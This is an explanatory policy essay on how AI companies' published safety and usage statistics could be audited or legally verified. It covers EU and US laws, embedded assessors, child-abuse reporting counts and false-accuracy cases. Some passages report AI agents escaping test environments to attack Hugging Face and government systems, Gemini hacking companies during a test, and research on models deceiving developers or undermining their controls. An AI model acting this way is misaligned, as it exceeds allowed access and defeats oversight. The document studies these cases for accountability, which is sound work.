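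How far the duties extend beyond web search is unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users, and that the chat function often doesn't search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. A narrow reading has precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging.

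On the narrowest reading, the law would miss the conversations that OpenAI's mental-health estimates are about, because ChatGPT often replies without searching when someone says they want to die. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for the broader reading, since OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to its search engine, and they argue that the chat function could be one. The risks that the law lists support their case. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, which a chatbot can cause without searching the web.

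The Act also gives outsiders two routes to data. Under one, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study these risks and OpenAI's response to them, subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. They could request data OpenAI has not published, such as the grader's error rates or last year's week-by-week prevalence. AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

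Unvetted researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service's interface. This gives them a lot of data about social networks, where posts are public, but very little about chatbots, because almost every conversation is private.

Regulators can also demand data, and unlike auditors, they don't need OpenAI to hire them again next year. To limit that dependence, Article 37 bars auditors from selling the company other services related to the matters they audit for a year before or after the audit, and from charging fees that depend on the result. But OpenAI still chooses its auditor. Since the duties begin in January 2027 and the audits are annual, the first published opinion on ChatGPT may not appear until 2028.

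### The White House Accord

In the United States, outside auditing of AI developers is voluntary. In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

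The accord, as publicly described, does not require companies to have their crisis rates, refusal rates or ban counts checked. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of safeguards around the most advanced models, including independent audits. An auditor might check how often a filter fails in real use, because that is evidence of whether the safeguard works. An estimate of how many users are in distress is less relevant to such an audit.

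Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator usually tests what a model can do or would do, while an auditor checks a company's statements against its records. A company could apparently keep the pledge by hiring only evaluators.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine model alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI presents the program as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz (2026) considers this plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

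The assessors' announcements don't mention user statistics as a subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their safety training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

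Transluce's project comes closest to auditing a deployment statistic, since OpenAI has published rates of deception in real ChatGPT traffic. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's internal tests miss much of the deception, readers will have reason to doubt those rates too. But Transluce is only allowed to read transcripts from training and test runs, so it can't recalculate the 2.1% rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

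### Who decides what the auditors publish

An audit helps the public only if the auditors can publish a bad result. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

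The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a ban would make the companies' statistics harder to compare, because an auditor who could see both OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs would be the ideal person to calculate their figures using the same definition and denominator.

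Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports, usually removes secret details, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

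On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's exception for new firms remains a concern, because a company that needed a favorable opinion could keep hiring new firms.

Redaction would be a bigger problem for an audit of a statistic than for most safety reports. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". If auditors working on those terms found that the true share of users showing suicidal planning was 0.3% rather than 0.15%, OpenAI could ask them to delete the 0.3% figure as non-public information, even though the purpose of the audit was to find it. The auditors could then say only that the restrictions had affected their conclusions.

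The agreement also has real protections. Transluce takes no payment and will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. The agreement bans publishing results about internal-only models, but this would matter little for deployment statistics, since the public uses released models. However, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and will negotiate the larger assessment that both sides intend for early 2027.

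*Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language account of a Reuters story, describes how OpenAI edited an outside report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public details. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. The account also notes that the White House Accord gives no method for independent reviews, so nothing in it would prevent a company from asking for similar edits.

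*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. But publishing a correction to a wrong statistic endangers nobody, and delaying it leaves people relying on the wrong figure for longer.

Access to employees matters as much as access to logs, because an auditor who sees only the published metrics can't discover the unpublished ones. For Facebook's shelved report, the evidence was in emails. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none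 of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors may ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The older worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Meta paid EY, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, to evaluate it, while conceding that this is not how it should work. Suppose a fifth of all published figures are seriously wrong, and a strict auditor approves one in ten of the wrong figures while a lenient auditor approves seven in ten. A clean opinion from the strict auditor lowers the chance that a figure is wrong from 20% to about 2%, but one from the lenient auditor lowers it only to about 15%. The public can't tell the two opinions apart, and companies with something to hide have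 a reason to prefer the lenient auditor.

### Claims precise enough to audit

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. The essay is about the risk that people lose control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Cotra thinks outsiders most need far more concrete evidence, some of it from independent investigators who form their own hypotheses instead of checking the company's.

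Deployment statistics are among the easier company claims to audit. "0.15% of weekly users" has a denominator and a time period, and an auditor with the written definition could test it as described above. But Cotra's objection applies to figures that lack a denominator or a starting rate, such as Anthropic's "about 5% of the time" for shortened reasoning or OpenAI's 65% cut in poor responses.

Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other people can judge the investigators. This would help readers tell strict auditors from lenient ones. EY's opinion on Facebook omits how many records it tested and how many errors it found, so readers must trust the firm's competence. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods, although Cotra acknowledges that METR withheld its prompts and code.

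Auditors of a crisis rate could go further without exposing any user by publishing the labeling guide and four counts. In the example above, they would report that they reviewed 1,200 flagged users and found 480 real cases, and reviewed 13,800 unflagged users and found four. Anyone who knew that the grader flags 0.3% of users could then calculate the rate as 0.3% × 480/1,200 + 99.7% × 4/13,800 = 0.149%.

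## Reports required by law and penalties for false figures

Auditors see only what a company agrees to show them, but a government can require a company to report a figure and punish it for publishing a false one. US law already requires AI developers to report one kind of misuse to an outside organization, which keeps its own count.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Federal law requires US companies to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, when they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services. They file through NCMEC's CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC also publishes the number of reports it receives from each company, so outsiders can compare a company's total with NCMEC's.

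OpenAI's total for January to June 2025 closely matches NCMEC's. OpenAI says it filed 75,027 reports, and The New York Times, using figures from NCMEC, reported 75,000, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The table also includes the same months of 2024, from *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and of 2026, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

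| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three items in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the jump in reports may come from how OpenAI grouped items. OpenAI also warns that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports. The 126,597 filings could therefore involve far fewer offenders or distinct images.

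The amount of content reported can also rise for reasons other than more abuse. ChatGPT gained users, and OpenAI may have improved its detection. Companies must report the content they find, but the law doesn't require them to look for it, so a company that doesn't scan may have nothing to report.

The number of reports depends heavily on whether platforms scan for this material. When EU rules barred platforms from scanning for it voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption let the scanning resume, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse presumably didn't fall that much in those months. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026, so a drop in European reports this year would be weak evidence of less abuse.

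New legal duties can sharply increase the number of reports companies file. A 2024 US law, the REPORT Act, extended companies' reporting duties to child sex trafficking. Online platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to the law.

Better detection can lower the number of images a company reports. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that it estimated would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If OpenAI reported every flagged image, the number it reported would fall by nearly half with no change in abuse.

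### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

Six months later, Bloomberg News revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning public web data before training models on it, and reporting anything that resembled known abuse images. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies file these reports, traces the confusion to a checkbox on NCMEC's form labeled "Generative AI". Some companies tick it for an image that AI made, others for a user's written request, and Amazon ticked it for old photographs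 in training data.

Most of the reports turned out not to concern abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, quotes a company spokesperson saying that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it reported in 2025, and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671.

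Amazon's scanner raised about 250 false flags for every correct one, although it rarely flagged a harmless item. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, a specificity of roughly 99.95%. At that specificity, OpenAI's estimate of users with possible psychosis or mania would also consist largely of false alarms. OpenAI's task is easier because people in distress are far more common among its users than abuse images are in web data, but recognizing a delusion also takes more judgment than matching an image against a database.

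NCMEC's published total for 2025 still includes Amazon's reports. Depending on what a reader wants to count, the same year yields very different figures.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Every report with some connection to generative AI |
| More than 400,000 | The same, without Amazon's training-data reports |
| More than 182,000 | Users possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material |
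| More than 7,000 | Users generating or possessing it |

The 182,000 figure is less certain than it looks. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, about 145,000 of those reports concern users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without writing a prompt, which makes it hard to know what they wanted. NCMEC also could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

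NCMEC could count Amazon's reports but could not check them. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor the digital fingerprints that had triggered the match, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week before the Bloomberg story. Other AI developers also filed incomplete reports. More than half of the reports from Character Technologies and xAI in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offense had happened, although NCMEC says that xAI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

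When companies do send the files, NCMEC can find errors in their reports. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. The companies' labels therefore missed about 93% of them. Some companies may not have known the files were AI-generated, because an image made with AI elsewhere can look like any other upload.

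The REPORT Act raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report, as NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* explains, whereas a false alarm has little consequence for a company. Readers should therefore worry more about overcounting in mandatory reports, and more about undercounting when a developer voluntarily publishes its own failure rate, because the incentive is then reversed.

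### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. It defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

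It is debatable whether this law covers ChatGPT. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says in *AB 1988* (2026), its analysis of a later bill, that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for other things.

The required count of referrals leaves out how many users were in crisis, how many of them the operator's detector missed, and how many people use the product. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first detects 900 and shows a hotline number once in each. The second detects 300 and shows the number four times in each. The second company reports 1,200 referrals and the first reports 900, so the second appears more diligent even though it gave no referral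 in 700 of the conversations.

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) analyzes an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, which would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. Operators would also have needed regular independent audits and had to publish a summary of the findings. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies objected that the reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit. The final law does not require either count or the audits. Operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they do not have to report what they measure.

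The referral count won't be easy to compare with OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning or intent, about 1.2 million users a week. If each received one referral a week, OpenAI would report about 62 million for a year. It could accurately report several times more, because the law's trigger covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm in general, or far fewer if it counted only Californians. The law doesn't specify whether the count covers users outside the state.

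SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives operators a reason to show the hotline number when in doubt, which would raise the count further. A lawsuit over an inaccurate annual report would be much harder to bring, because a user would have to show that the inaccuracy had caused an injury.

The later bill, AB 1988, could have produced a more useful figure. As introduced in April 2026, it would require a chatbot to stop responding after a second sign of crisis within 72 hours until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Operators would also have to report on these pauses each year. If the reports had to include the moderators' decisions, readers could see how often the detector was right.

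### SB 53 and the incidents below its threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies under the law design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check what they say.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

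A few deployment statistics could fall under this ban. Anthropic has said that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and that its biology classifier still triggers on harmful research. Both statements arguably concern its management of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could face a penalty if it knew either was false. The good-faith exception would probably cover a developer that honestly reported a count from a poor detector. False figures on sycophancy, refusals of harmless requests or users in crisis would normally fall outside the ban.

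SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI.

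A breach in which nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion does not meet the definition of a qualifying incident. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a developer's loss of control of the model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Agents escaping a test environment arguably come close to this category, but the attack targeted another company, and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment.

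From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents with identifying details removed. If the reporting threshold doesn't change, the state could accurately report zero incidents for a year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered Australian government systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. It concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident.

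The European Union's AI Act is somewhat broader. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents is not binding.

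GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specifying the data that developers must preserve. Preserving data would also help people check deployment statistics, since companies routinely delete some of the conversations behind their figures. But if near misses became reportable in 2028, the number of reported incidents would rise that year even if models had become safer, much as trafficking reports rose after the REPORT Act.

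None of these American laws requires a developer to publish its models' rates of sycophancy or deception, the share of harmless requests they refuse, usage totals, or counts of banned accounts, successful appeals and police referrals. Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of most misuse is unknown, and that could remain true even after companies have complied with all of these laws. The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further by requiring services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

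### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Ordinary consumer-protection law can still apply when a company publishes a figure voluntarily. The best-known AI case concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it and gave the company patient data in real time.

Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model produces. The two limits are equal. The company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Its claim implied fewer than 54 severe hallucinations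 per 5.4 million summaries, while a true rate of one in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. The state did not publish its own error rate, and "likely" could mean either that investigators had found too many errors or that they had found too little evidence for the claim.

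By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe errors was below 1 per 100,000. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person. If there were one severe error, Pieces would have needed to check about 474,000 summaries. It had produced enough summaries for such a study, but a buyer would have had good reason to ask whether it had done one.

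The settlement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, carried no financial penalty. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or testing, and it must disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable risks and about misuses that make errors more likely. The agreement ends after five years.

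Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the company accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which Pieces said doesn't mention the safety of its products. Pieces also argued that it had spent years building its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity because no industry-wide system existed. The state can end the agreement after as little as one year if the company asks.

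The argument about classification has some merit. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 summaries contain an error and the company considers only one of those errors severe. Its claim of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would be correct by its own definition, but a doctor who considered 50 of the others severe too would find a rate 51 times as high. Requiring Pieces to explain the metric addresses this problem, but a hospital would still need the error counts for the lower categories to judge how much the rate depends on the definition. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the rate was false.

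### The Federal Trade Commission and accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, where random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

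The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might therefore have been roughly right for student essays and scientific abstracts but misleading for the marketing copy and blog posts that customers also wanted to check. The FTC's order, finalized that August, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

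Under US advertising law, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it makes the claim. A regulator can therefore win a case without knowing the true figure, by showing that the company lacked evidence for its claim. This matters for deployment statistics because outsiders usually can't establish the true figure. The FTC can also demand internal documents, which would show how a developer produced a figure like "85% fewer" interventions.

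The law applies more easily to some figures than others. A claim that a new model refuses fewer harmless requests is close to an advertisement, because it may lead customers to buy the product. An estimate of how many users are suicidal is unlikely to attract buyers, so a regulator would find it harder to argue that an error in it had misled them. Precise claims are also easier to challenge than vague ones. Pieces gave a limit that investigators could test, whereas a company that promises "significantly fewer" errors runs less risk but also gives its customers less information.

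### Figures in a share offering

Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus it gives to investors. People who buy the shares can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

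Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a financial reason to ask how the company counted its users, and they can insist on seeing the records before the offering. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance that companies reporting operating metrics such as user counts should define them, explain how they calculate them, and disclose significant changes of method. OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts often omit this information.

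Twitter's filings show the strength and the limits of these rules. For years, Twitter told investors that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts, and warned that the true share could be higher. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate because it relied on private account data. Elon Musk disputed the figure when he tried to back out of buying the company in 2022. In the lawsuit that followed, a judge ordered Twitter to hand over data on 9,000 accounts that its reviewers had sampled in one quarter.

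A random sample of 9,000 accounts would measure a rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point, if the reviewers labeled the accounts correctly. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter before the trial, so the court never ruled on the estimate. Twitter's warning might also have protected the company, since clearly stating how uncertain a figure is tells investors much of what they need to know.

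Securities law covers facts that matter to a reasonable investor, which would include a false count of paying users in a prospectus but might not include a wrong sycophancy rate. Developers can also reduce their exposure by leaving a figure out. Omitting a crisis rate, for example, would be a problem mainly if disclosure rules required the figure or if its absence made another statement in the prospectus misleading, such as a claim that the product was safe for people in distress. Any damages would go to shareholders who had lost money, so users who had relied on the same figure would have to use consumer-protection law.
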